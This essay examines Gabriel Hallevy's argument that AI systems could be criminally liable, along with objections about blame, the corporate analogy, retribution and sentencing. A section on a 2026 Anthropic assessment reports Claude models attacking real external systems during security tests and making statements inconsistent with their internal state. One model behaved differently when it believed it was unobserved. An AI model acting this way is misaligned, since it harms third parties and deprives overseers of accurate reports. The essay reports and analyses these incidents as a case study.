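# Philosophical Objections to Gabriel Hallevy's Case for AI Criminal Liability

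## Hallevy's case for convicting an AI system

The question of AI criminal liability is who, or what, a court should convict when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The obvious candidates are the people who made or used the system. Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, has argued since 2010 that a court could also convict the system itself under existing criminal law, if the system meets every element of the offence.

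*Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a 2021 article in the Australian barristers' journal *Bar News*, counts Hallevy's work among the more influential on AI criminal liability. Giannini's doctoral thesis for the universities of Florence and Maastricht, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats him as the predecessor of almost all later discussion. Critics of convicting AI systems object that a machine cannot deserve blame, that punishing one cannot be retribution, and that people could avoid blame by shifting it to a machine. The strength of these objections depends on what exactly Hallevy claims.

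### The legal terms

A crime normally has two parts. The *actus reus* is the external element, made up of the conduct, its circumstances and any result the offence requires. The *mens rea* is the mental element, such as intent, recklessness or negligence. Murder and careless killing can share an actus reus, conduct that causes another person's death, and differ only in mens rea.

Culpability is a wider concept than mens rea and means being at fault in a way that deserves blame. Someone can have the mental state named in an offence without being culpable. A five-year-old who pockets a toy in a shop may intend to take it, but few people would call the child a thief. Giannini notes that in American doctrine, mens rea has gradually lost its older sense of blameworthiness and now refers mainly to the specific mental state an offence requires.

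Criminal liability, legal personhood and moral agency are also easy to confuse. An entity is criminally liable when a court may convict it. It is a legal person when the law lets it hold rights or duties, such as owning property or owing a debt. It is a moral agent when it can grasp moral reasons and act on them, and so can deserve blame. A newborn baby is a legal person but is neither criminally liable nor a moral agent. A company is a legal person that courts can convict, but philosophers still argue about whether it is a moral agent. Convicting an AI system would therefore not prove that it is a moral agent, and punishing it might still make no sense even if the law made it a person. *Forms of Robot Liability* mentions personhood as one suggested way of making AI devices liable, but concludes that criminal punishment of robots is at present neither coherent nor feasible.

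### Three models of liability

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models of criminal liability for offenses involving AI. The article, which also appeared in Turkish as Hallevy (2018), *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu*, opens with the death of a worker in a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. In Hallevy's telling, a robot identified the man as a threat to its task, calculated that the most effective way to remove the threat was to push him into an adjacent machine, did so with its hydraulic arm and went back to work. The case raises the question of who should be held criminally liable for the killing.

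The perpetration-via-another model treats the AI system as a tool. When someone commits a crime through a child or a person with a severe mental illness, criminal law has long treated that someone as the perpetrator and the person used as an "innocent agent". Hallevy imagines a programmer who writes software for a robot, has it placed in a factory and makes it set the building on fire at night, when the factory is empty. The law attributes the robot's act to the programmer, who had the intent, and convicts the programmer of arson. The robot is not liable, just as a screwdriver used in a burglary is not.

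Under the natural-probable-consequence model, a programmer or user can be liable for an offence they did not intend. Suppose a pilot switches on an autopilot programmed to protect the mission, then sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back. The software classes the attempt as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot, perhaps by triggering the ejector seat. Nobody intended the death, but if a reasonable programmer should have foreseen it, the programmer is liable for negligent killing in any legal system that has such an offence.

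Hallevy treats a programmer who was already planning a crime more harshly. If someone programs a system to rob a bank and it kills a person who resists, the programmer is liable for the killing as an offence of knowledge and intent, even though the plan included no killing. The rule comes from the law on accomplices, who can be liable for further offences that were a foreseeable result of a joint criminal plan. As Giannini sets out the scheme, it would be wrong to punish a programmer who neither intended a crime nor was negligent.

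The direct liability model matters most in that last case, because it concerns the AI system alone. If a system that controls a hydraulic arm swings it and hits somebody nearby, it has performed the external element of an assault. If it also has the mental element, Hallevy would convict it of assault, just as he would a human.

The models can apply together. Hallevy insists that the machine's liability adds to any human's and never replaces it, which is also his main reply to the worry that people will hide behind machines. One AI system can also be liable for what another does. In Giannini's example, one AI system programs another to break into a computer. The second system does so, then uses the access to steal the victim's identity and commit a series of frauds. The second system would be directly liable for the frauds, and the first would be liable for them as a natural and probable consequence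 of the break-in it programmed.

### The direct model, element by element

Existing law can already convict a person who uses a robot to commit arson. The controversy is about direct liability, where Hallevy starts from the rule that an entity is liable if it has both elements of an offence, and no other capacity matters. He writes that a spider can move but has no mens rea, so its bite is not a crime. A parrot can repeat a slander without meeting the mental element of defamation. An AI system may lack creativity, but under his rule this doesn't exempt it from liability, just as it doesn't exempt the many people courts convict who lack creativity too.

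He worked the elements out most fully in a later book, Hallevy (2015), *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

Many criminal lawyers hold that conduct counts as an act only if it comes from the will, so a man whose arm jerks and hits someone during a seizure has not acted. Giannini reports that Hallevy rejects this as a "mongrel requirement" from the past and accepts any outward physical performance as an act. Even very simple machines can then satisfy the conduct requirement. Omissions satisfy it even more easily, since a system with a duty to act only has to stand idle. For results, Hallevy uses the "but for" test, under which a system's conduct caused a death if the death would not have happened without it.

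Giannini adds that defining a criminal act without reference to the will is far from the dominant view in Western criminal law. Hallevy promotes his argument as an application of existing law, but where that law requires a willed movement, he has changed it at the first step, before considering the machine's mind.

Hallevy divides the awareness requirement into two parts. The system must take in factual data through its senses and form a usable general picture from that data. He gives the example of a robot guard whose sensors pick up a movement or a sound. The robot calls on whoever is there to identify themselves and checks the answer against its memory. A human prison guard does much the same, comparing a voice and a face with those of people he remembers, but the robot never falls asleep. Hallevy concludes that AI systems meet the awareness requirement better than humans do.

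The test does not require experience or understanding, so even a doorbell camera with face recognition would arguably pass it. Hallevy could accept that result, since he thinks the law requires no more, but he does not seem to want to. In his 2013 book *When Robots Kill*, he reserved this kind of liability for "strong AI". Charney, in her review of the book, *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, complains that he never specifies the minimum capabilities and leaves readers to piece together the definition. She also found that the AI of the time failed his tests for awareness and volition. This second complaint has lost much of its force because it concerned the machines of a decade ago, but the first does not depend on the state of the technology.

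Intent is harder to attribute to an AI system. In the 2010 article, Hallevy identifies specific intent with having a purpose, and observes that a programmer can give an AI system a purpose to act on. He argues more carefully in the 2015 book. Intent concerns the future and need not be realistic. In Hallevy's example, a person may intend to become an elephant but cannot be aware of being one. Courts therefore rarely prove intent directly, but they may presume it when the offender, aware of what he was doing, foresaw the result as very probable. A chess program can estimate that a move will very probably win and choose the move on that basis. A system that estimates in the same way that its conduct will very probably kill someone, and goes ahead, meets the conditions of the presumption. Giannini reports Hallevy's conclusion that a court can therefore presume that such a system has intent.

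Hallevy calls the presumption an "evidential substitute", meaning that it stands in for direct proof. That is reasonable for human defendants, because we already know that humans form intentions and only need to decide whether this one did. But whether a machine forms intentions at all is in dispute, and a rule of evidence cannot settle that. Hallevy's best answer is probably the older one, that having a goal and acting on it is all the law means by intent.

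Most offences do not require a particular emotion, but a few do, such as hate crimes. Hallevy accepts that an AI system without emotions cannot commit these.

Negligence, finally, is a failure to be aware of something by an offender who was able to be aware of it, when a reasonable person could and should have been. With the help of an expert in computer science, a court would examine the machine learning process that led to the bad decision and ask three questions:

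1. Was the AI system unaware of the fact in question?
2. Does it have the general capability of forming awareness of that fact?
3. Could a reasonable person have been aware of it?

Hallevy applies this to a medical system that learns from past cases to diagnose disease. It misdiagnoses one patient, who receives the wrong treatment and dies. If the analysis shows negligence, the system has committed negligent homicide. The programmer, who never meant it to harm anyone, may also be liable under the probable-consequence rule.

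Criminal law excuses some people even when they meet the elements of an offence. Hallevy says these excuses can apply to machines too, with adjustments. A computer virus might support a defence like intoxication, and a malfunction might support something like insanity. Infancy is harder for him to deal with. The law traditionally excused children because they could not understand that what they did was wrong, but a court could convict a child if the prosecution proved that the child could tell right from wrong. Hallevy replies that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. His source is a 2008 paper on a simulator for controlling wheeled robots, which is weak support for a claim about knowing right from wrong.

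### What the argument rests on

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. An entity is criminally liable if it meets the external and mental elements of an offence. Morality is never a further condition.
2. An AI system can meet both elements.
3. There is no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI system.
4. So a court can convict an AI system under existing law.

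Hallevy's argument depends most on the first premise. Under it, the prosecution need not show that the offender is wicked, or even capable of moral understanding. Hallevy builds his argument so that he does not have to answer the separate question of whether an offender who meets the elements deserves blame.

The third premise, the comparison with corporations, is meant to make the conclusion look less strange. Under a maxim with Roman roots, a body of people could not commit a crime, and Hallevy recounts that companies went unpunished for centuries until an English court imposed criminal liability on one in 1635. Although companies have neither bodies nor souls, lawyers found ways for them to satisfy both elements and for courts to sentence them. Hallevy argues that AI should be no different. He also extends the comparison to legal rights. In an email quoted in Hot Air's *When robots break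 the law* (2015), he described criminal liability as part of a "deal" that gives corporations certain basic rights, including the right to sue humans and even their own shareholders.

According to Giannini, Ying Hu, a legal scholar who also defends criminal liability for some robots, objects that Hallevy seems to assume that the step from companies to robots needs little justification. Giannini herself describes corporations as proxies for humans, and AI systems as neither humans nor proxies for them. When a court convicts a company, people in that company knew things and made decisions. An AI system that acts on what it has learned may have no such people behind it, and Hallevy wants the direct model for exactly those cases.

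Hallevy ends the 2010 article by suggesting that it would be outrageous to leave AI outside the criminal law, and by asking what more anyone could need. He is much more guarded in the preface to the 2015 book, where he writes that perhaps no criminal liability should fall on technological systems, "at least yet". But he adds that if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are, "this odd consequence is inevitable".

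Hallevy's thesis is therefore conditional. If the definitions stay the same and AI systems satisfy them, then AI systems are criminally liable. Someone who thinks it absurd to convict a machine can accept this and conclude that the definitions should change. To refute Hallevy, a critic has to show that the law already requires more than the two elements, or that AI systems do not really have them. An argument that convicting machines would be unwise or unjust does not refute the conditional, though it does count against Hallevy's 2010 recommendation to convict them.

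His later work shows no change of view. The abstract of Hallevy (2019), *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, offers the same three models "within the current definitions of criminal law", as does the abstract of his 2024 chapter of the same title.

Two of the main opposing texts bear on Hallevy's position, but neither is a reply to him. John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) is about people's wish to punish someone when a robot does harm and nobody deserves punishment. *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, is about proposals to make AI systems legal persons.

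## Whether an AI system can deserve blame

Hallevy's thesis holds only if the law asks for nothing beyond the two elements of an offence. Many critics think it also asks for an offender who can deserve blame. Their argument goes like this:

1. To convict someone of a crime is to say that they are to blame for it.
2. Only a moral agent can be to blame.
3. AI systems are not moral agents.
4. So a court that convicts an AI system says something false.

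Hallevy doesn't need to argue about whether AI systems are moral agents, because he rejects the premise that a conviction requires moral blame. In his view, a guilty verdict means only that the defendant met the elements of the offense.

### Whether a conviction always means blame

Strict liability offences, for which the prosecution need not prove mens rea, are the best evidence on Hallevy's side. A butcher who sells bad meat may be guilty even if he took every care and had no way of knowing the meat was bad, and few people would blame him. But many lawyers dislike such offences for this reason. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) quote the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who objects that strict liability unjustly portrays innocent people as wrongdoers. His objection makes sense only if a conviction normally means blame. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that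 many American states have drawn on, also lists protecting faultless conduct from criminal condemnation among its general purposes.

The insanity defence is a harder problem for Hallevy. A man who kills his neighbour under the delusion that God has commanded it intends to kill and does so, which meets both elements of murder. A court may still acquit him because he lacked the moral capacity to appreciate that the killing was wrong. Hallevy would extend a similar defence to machines that malfunction, but a machine can lack moral understanding even when it is working exactly as its makers intended.

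Young children are the closer comparison, since there is nothing wrong with a five-year-old who can't yet understand why stealing is bad. If courts treated AI systems as they traditionally treated children, prosecutors would have to prove moral understanding as well as the two elements. Hallevy answers that most algorithms can analyse what is permitted and forbidden. But that is an attempt to show that AI systems meet this condition, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no such condition exists.

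In Germany the first premise is close to constitutional law. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) chose Germany as the hard case because they reasoned that if robot liability could fit there, it could fit anywhere. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1952 that adults may be blamed for breaking the law because they can choose right over wrong. In 2009 the constitutional court added that not even a constitutional amendment could abolish the principle of blameworthiness. Hallevy's claim about existing law therefore fails in Germany unless an AI system can deserve blame. American law is more pragmatic, and Hallevy can point to real exceptions there, but the excuses for insanity and infancy suggest that even American law usually requires a defendant capable of moral understanding.

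### What a moral agent needs

Critics disagree about what AI systems lack. Some say that a machine has no real beliefs or intentions, an objection Abbott and Sarch call the narrow form of the "eligibility challenge". On this view, a machine without mental states cannot have mens rea, so a court that convicted it of an offence requiring mens rea would do so without proof of every element. According to Gless and colleagues, German theorists raise a similar problem about the act itself, which many of them think requires an autonomous will. A self-driving car may "decide" not to stop at a junction because it has learned that it has right of way. Gless and colleagues wrote that it was an open question whether that decision comes from a will of the car's own or merely from its programming.

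Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that this demand misreads the law. Intent, they say, has never been simply a description of inner mental states, and courts routinely infer it, impute it and even treat it as a fiction. This is true of much legal practice, but a human defendant can usually rebut the inference by showing that he did not in fact intend the result. It would be odd to allow this if intent were only a useful fiction.

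Other critics argue that blame requires consciousness. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, a paper on AI and ethics in criminal law, cites the philosopher Kenneth Himma and treats consciousness as a prerequisite of both legal and moral agency. Gless and colleagues draw on Locke and Kant to require self-consciousness. Locke held that people are accountable for their past acts because they are conscious of them as their own. According to Kant, someone who is conscious of himself knows that his own will caused the act and that he could have refrained.

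There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so a court could hardly apply this condition. It is also not obvious why blame should depend on consciousness. The reason may be that a being that feels nothing can't feel guilt or care whom it hurts. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, reports that those who doubt companies are moral agents often tie moral agency to emotion in this way, and replies that companies are emotional entities too. A defender of AI agency might find it easier to deny that blame requires emotion than to argue that AI systems have emotions.

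For criminal law, the most important condition is probably a grasp of moral reasons, because the excuses for insanity and infancy concern whether a person has it. Melissaris (2023) reports the common objection that robots lack the practical reasoning that responsibility requires. Gless and colleagues argue that an entity without a conscience cannot take part in a dialogue on ethical issues or respond to reproach, so it makes little sense to treat it as culpable. They think this holds even on a German theory that ignores free will and treats blame as a way of restoring public trust in a broken rule. On that theory, a crime threatens the rule only if the offender could have been challenging it, which small children and robots cannot do.

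But Gless and colleagues expressly limited their claims to the robots of 2016. John Danaher's article on the retribution gap is from the same year, so its doubts about machine minds also concern systems older than today's language models. Current models can discuss the ethics of an action at length and answer a reproach with something that reads like an apology, so they at least appear to take part in ethical dialogue.

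It is unclear whether language models understand the reasons they give. A thief may know why stealing is wrong and steal anyway, and we blame him because he knows, whereas a tape recorder that plays the words "stealing is wrong" understands nothing. A language model that breaks a rule it has just recited could be like either of them, and we can't tell which from its words alone. We would get better evidence by changing the morally relevant facts of a situation and seeing whether the model's conduct changes too.

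Gless and colleagues suggest that culpability would no longer be out of the question if programmers gave future robots a system of "merits" and "demerits" for their decisions. This is a surprisingly low bar, since many AI systems already learn from scores of this kind. But a low score indicates only that an action counts against the system, as losing a pawn does in chess, not that the action wronged anybody.

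The last condition is that an agent's goals be its own. Gless and colleagues observe that robots can work out how to reach a goal but do not set their own goals. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because of its history. The article relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that whether people are autonomous depends partly on how they came to have their values. In Mele's best-known example, a university dean has a relaxed philosopher secretly brainwashed overnight into sharing the values of a workaholic colleague. Although the two now have the same values, only the colleague's are really her own.

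If that is right, better technology won't make an AI system deserve blame, since somebody will always have designed or trained it. One reply is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Mele's defenders can say that children gradually become able to question what their parents taught them, whereas brainwashing bypasses that ability. An AI system that could examine and revise its trained aims would fall somewhere between the child and the brainwashed person.

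Another weakness of the authorship objection to Hallevy is that criminal courts seldom ask about authorship. In 1976 an American jury convicted Patty Hearst, a kidnapped newspaper heiress, of bank robbery, although her lawyers argued that her captors had brainwashed her. The jury may have been wrong, but a critic who says that the law *already* requires authorship needs better evidence than philosophers' intuitions about brainwashing.

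### Hu's smart robot

Ying Hu accepts that a criminal should be a moral agent and argues that some robots could qualify. Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, sets three conditions for liability:

1. The robot has algorithms that can make nontrivial, morally relevant decisions.
2. It can communicate its moral decisions to humans.
3. Its makers or users let it act on its environment without immediate human supervision.

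Hu considers a decision morally relevant if ordinary members of society might see the options as right or wrong. The robot might decide by strict rules, by broader principles or by weighing the interests at stake. A self-driving car would make such a decision if it chose between braking hard, which endangers its passenger, and swerving towards a cyclist.

Hu defends Hallevy's conclusion but not his argument for it. She objects that he moves too quickly from companies to robots. She also thinks he needs to justify using criminal law at all, because showing that a machine fits the definition of an offence doesn't explain why anyone should prosecute it. She argues that society requires minimum moral standards, and that calling a robot a criminal when it falls short of them censures the wrong.

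Hu draws on the philosophy of companies to argue that a robot can act intentionally. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of its chain of command and its rules for what counts as a company decision. In his view, when directors approve a merger under those rules, the merger is the company's act, done for the company's reasons. Hu argues that a robot's moral algorithms are functionally similar, so the robot acts for its own reasons, and therefore intentionally, when it follows them. She also cites Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can judge them on the evidence and controls which option it takes. If that is enough to make a company a moral agent, Hu sees no reason to deny that a sophisticated robot can be one too.

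The weak point is Hu's first condition, which a robot can meet by making decisions that matter morally to *us*, even if it doesn't understand that they matter. A hospital scheduling program that ranks patients for surgery makes choices that ordinary people would call right or wrong, and it might do so with a short formula. Hu could say that this is too trivial to count, but then her condition would depend mostly on the word "nontrivial". She openly wants a "less human-centric account of moral agency", but anyone who thinks blame requires understanding will see this as changing the meaning of "blame".

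The communication condition may be the more demanding one. In the abstract, Hu requires that the robot communicate the *reasons* behind its moral decisions, and *Robot Criminal Liability* (2024), a handbook chapter that restates the case, requires that it be able to explain them. Language models produce explanations easily, but those explanations may not be true.

### Whether companies are agents only because of their people

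Hu and Hallevy both use companies to support their arguments. Hallevy's argument requires only the legal fact that courts convict companies, while Hu's requires that companies be moral agents for a reason that also applies to machines.

One of Pettit's examples shows why someone might think a company has a mind of its own. Three members of a firm must decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable.

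| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Bearable cost? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member opposes buying the device. But if the firm votes on the three questions separately and follows the results, it must buy the device. The firm then holds a judgment that none of its members holds, so its conclusions are not just the sum of theirs.

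But people supplied every entry in the table. Member B and the others all understood what it would mean for a colleague to lose a hand. The procedure combined their understanding into a new conclusion but added no understanding of its own. This is consistent with Abbott and Sarch's account of corporate culpability, in which a company weighs reasons "through [its] members". An AI system may have an equally elaborate procedure but no members who understand anything.

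In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote Hallevy's claim that it would be unreasonable to refuse AI systems what the law grants companies, since AI systems physically simulate human attributes far better. They reject the comparison because companies consist of agents and act through agents, while AI systems do neither. They also doubt that companies are to blame at all. They argue that a company is excused if the humans who brought about its act are responsible for it, and that if none of them is responsible, it still doesn't follow that the company is.

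Bhargava and Velasquez do not claim to show that AI systems can't be responsible. They even suggest that arguing directly for AI responsibility may be easier than arguing from the comparison with companies. They also accept that corporate personhood might serve as legal precedent for the personhood of robots. So the comparison can still help Hallevy's legal argument, but it does little to show that a machine deserves blame.

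### Abbott and Sarch on eligibility

Unlike Hu, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch claim only that AI systems might have legal culpability, which demands less than real moral responsibility. They offer three answers to the broad form of the eligibility challenge, the objection that AI cannot weigh reasons and so falls outside criminal law altogether.

One way to attribute a guilty mind to an AI system is to impute a human's mental state to it. American courts already do this to companies under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, which treats an employee's mental state as the company's if the employee was acting within the job and for the company's benefit. A court could likewise attribute a developer's intent to an AI system. But when a developer has a guilty mind, prosecutors can charge the developer, so the hard cases are those in which no developer has one. Abbott and Sarch imagine two expert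 programmers whose contributions to a car's software interact in a way neither could have foreseen, so that the car deliberately hits people in striped shirts. Neither programmer has a guilty mind that a court could attribute to the car.

Another answer is to create strict liability offences that only AI systems can commit. Abbott and Sarch argue that Duff's complaint about condemning the innocent loses its force here because an AI system has no interests that a conviction could harm. But even strict liability requires a voluntary act, usually understood as a movement guided by conscious mental representations. Legislators could drop that requirement for machines, or give AI systems a legal duty to avoid certain harms and punish failures to meet it. Either change would require new law, whereas Hallevy promised to apply existing law. Abbott and Sarch also worry that convictions without fault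 would dilute the condemnation that gives criminal law its point.

Their most ambitious answer is to infer mens rea from the system's behaviour. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they treat intending a result as guiding one's conduct towards it. A court would decide whether a car intended to hit a pedestrian by asking whether it was looking for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusting its driving accordingly. The car would count as knowing a fact if it was disposed to act on that fact, affirm it when asked and change its plans on learning otherwise. Recklessness would require awareness of a substantial risk that fell short of practical certainty.

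This is more careful than Hallevy's presumption of intent, because it specifies what to look for in the machine. It still needs to show why a machine with mens rea would be culpable. Abbott and Sarch define criminal culpability as insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. They would let the law deem a system culpable if it can take account of human interests and legal requirements but acts in a way that is inconsistent with giving them proper weight. For humans, they treat an illegal act without a defence as conclusive proof of insufficient regard. That works because the law has already excused small children and people with severe mental illness, so the remaining defendants can generally give others proper regard. The law has not sorted machines in this way. A self-driving car that runs someone over because it classified him as a shadow has shown no more disregard than a driver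 blinded by the sun.

Abbott and Sarch themselves call this answer speculative. They conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that doing so would require radical legal changes and that better alternatives are available. If they are right, Hallevy's conclusion is defensible in theory, but not as an application of existing law.

### A case from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which the models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic called the behaviour reckless, meaning "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

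In law, however, a person is reckless if he *knows* of a substantial and unjustified risk and acts anyway. A hunter who fires at a shape he realises may be a person is reckless, while one who never considers the possibility is at most negligent. Anthropic's definition of recklessness doesn't mention awareness, so a court would have to look for it separately, and whether the court would find it seems to depend on the model.

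Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it and almost never questioned that assumption, which looks more like negligence. The case against Claude Mythos 5 is stronger. It repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they weren't, and sometimes noted that its next step would work whether they were real or not. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. On Abbott and Sarch's behavioural test, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that it was aware of the risk.

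However, the prosecutor would have to be careful about relying on the model's statements. Anthropic at first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now regrets basing such strong claims about belief on the models' own statements. Its study of Mythos 5's internal activity found weak evidence that some of those statements were inconsistent with the model's internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. Hallevy would have to address this problem in his tests for awareness too, since even reasoning written out in plain English doesn't settle what the machine was aware of here.

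A finding of legal recklessness would not be enough to establish blame. Some evidence suggests that the models respond to the kind of reason that matters morally. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A third model, built for internal research, stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, and later acknowledged its biased reasoning when questioned. A human who behaved like this would seem to understand that breaking into other people's systems is wrong. But the research model continued attacking in most re-runs, and Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

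Such inconsistency doesn't prove that a model lacks moral understanding, since people also rationalise and tailor their confessions to the audience. With people, though, we have independent grounds to think they understand what they are confessing to. These models' behaviour could reflect a weak grasp of moral reasons, or training that makes certain cues lower the chance of an attack. A court could perhaps find the legal element of recklessness without deciding which explanation is right, but it could not honestly call the model blameworthy.

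## Retribution and the point of punishing a machine

Courts normally sentence the offenders they convict, so Hallevy also has to explain what sentencing a machine would achieve. Retributivists hold that the state should punish wrongdoers because they deserve it, and only as much as they deserve. If an AI system deserves no punishment, punishing it can't be retribution, even if the people it has hurt still want somebody to suffer.

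### Danaher's retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, predicts that this wish will increasingly go unmet. His argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people want to blame and punish it, or someone responsible for it, and many philosophers think they are right.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more such harms.
3. So people will want to punish the robots or those behind them, such as manufacturers and programmers.
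4. But neither the robots nor those people will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish somebody and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

He means robots that can do many things without human control, such as self-driving cars. A remotely piloted drone creates no gap because its pilot can be blamed.

The retribution gap is different from a compensation gap, which arises when nobody has to pay the victim. If a robot injures a pedestrian in a way its maker could not reasonably have foreseen, the maker may not be liable for negligence. Danaher thinks lawmakers can solve this by making companies pay regardless of fault, or by setting up an insurance fund. Mulligan (2018) gives an example in *Revenge against Robots* of why money may not be enough. A driver hits a pedestrian, and a public fund quickly pays the victim at least as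 much as a court would have awarded. The driver walks away and perhaps never thinks about it again. Many victims would find this frustrating, even though they had lost no money.

Danaher draws on psychology and anthropology to show that people want retribution. People tend to see agents behind events that no agent caused. Every human society practises punishment, and in experiments people pay to punish those who break a group's norms. His most direct evidence comes from the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people fit punishment to the seriousness of the wrong and the offender's blameworthiness. Even people who say they favour deterrence often punish this way.

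The prediction that robots will cause more harm needs less support. Danaher mentions a robot that killed a worker in a German car plant in 2015. Robots could be safer than humans and still cause more harm than they do now, because they will be doing more.

The claim that nobody will deserve punishment is more open to dispute. Danaher doubts that robots have the intentions and the sensitivity to moral reasons that blame requires. He also argues that machine learning produces behaviour the makers neither intended nor expected, and that large teams build these systems, so each person would bear only a small share of any blame. It would be unfair to punish people for what they could not reasonably have expected. A prosecutor could call it reckless to release any autonomous machine that might do harm, but we don't say this about other useful devices.

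Danaher also doubts that punishing a robot would satisfy anyone. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted to see bankers punished, not just banks fined. The comparison with robots is imperfect, since many people believed that particular bankers were guilty and had escaped punishment. People might react differently if they accepted that no human was at fault.

Danaher claims only that as robots become more autonomous, people will more often want to punish someone when no one deserves punishment. He does not object to the use of robots, and he allows that it will sometimes be right to blame a robot or its maker.

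### Blaming the robot or the boss

Danaher considers two ways to close the gap. One is for people to blame the robot. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and someone hurt by a robot might find similar relief. Danaher cites an experiment in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was. But they blamed it less if it explained what it was doing, and another study found that people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. Danaher thinks neither a robot's explanations nor its looks should affect blame. Cars and military drones, which may do the most damage, don't need to look human. Even if blaming the robot satisfied everyone, he says, it shouldn't satisfy a retributivist, because people would have tricked themselves into thinking they had found a culprit.

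The other way is to treat managers like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. If the law made this clear in advance, managers would know what they were taking on and would have a reason to build in safeguards such as an off switch. Danaher grants these advantages but worries about cases like that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for war crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people think his punishment was unjust.

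A similarly strict rule could punish managers who don't deserve it, while a looser one could leave nobody to punish. Danaher adds that a strict rule might delay life-saving robots, such as safer cars. Such a rule would also be hard to apply to a robot built by a scattered network of people with nobody in charge.

### Whether the gap matters

If the gap does open, Danaher expects three consequences. Angry people may blame scapegoats, such as programmers who did nothing wrong. They may also lose trust in a legal system that can't find anyone to punish, and some may turn to vigilantism. The public may also become more receptive to reformers who think punishment should aim at reducing harm, though whether that is welcome depends on one's view of retribution.

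A retributivist can reply that there is no gap. Justice fails when someone who deserves punishment escapes it, and here nobody deserves it. Danaher accepts this account of what retributivism requires, but he worries about what frustrated people will do. Retributivists have as much reason as anyone to fear that innocent programmers will suffer as a result.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, uses an argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman to question the intuitions behind the wish to punish. When we are angry, we feel that a wrongdoer should suffer whether or not any good comes of it. But anger probably evolved because punishing people did have good consequences, such as deterring cheats. We would then have this feeling even if punishment had no value apart from its consequences, so the feeling is not evidence that punishment has such value.

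Kraaijeveld illustrates the danger of acting on such feelings with a case from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with her death. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure of the attackers' motives, but the attacks look like scapegoating. He recommends practising a rule until it becomes automatic: if I learn that a robot has caused harm and can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is the wrong response.

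The debunking argument shows less here than it first seems to, because Kraaijeveld accepts that something other than intuition might justify retribution, and retributivists already agree that nobody should be punished when nobody deserves it. Kraaijeveld's practical advice is sensible, but the angriest people are probably the least likely to follow it.

### Hallevy's sentences

Convicting a robot seems unlikely to close the gap, because Hallevy himself concedes on page 210 of his 2015 book that retribution and deterrence are of no use in punishing the machine itself. He relies on rehabilitation and incapacitation instead. Retribution is usually meant to make the offender suffer, and deterrence works mainly through fear. A machine that feels nothing can neither suffer nor be afraid, but engineers can retrain it or switch it off.

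Hallevy may have given up on deterrence too quickly, since a sentence can also deter people other than the offender. Abbott and Sarch think punishing AI could have this general deterrent effect, for example on developers, but the alternatives they prefer, such as wider civil liability, could deter them too.

In his 2010 article, Hallevy identifies the purpose of each human punishment and proposes a way to serve it with a machine. Prison takes away a person's freedom to act, so an AI system's prison term would be a ban on useful tasks for a fixed period. Community service would still be work for the public. The death penalty would be permanent shutdown, which for software means deletion. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) report that both Charney and the legal scholar S. M. Solaiman criticised these proposals,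 and also ask who the accused would be when an AI system exists in several versions. If a court has one copy of a chatbot deleted, thousands of others may still be running.

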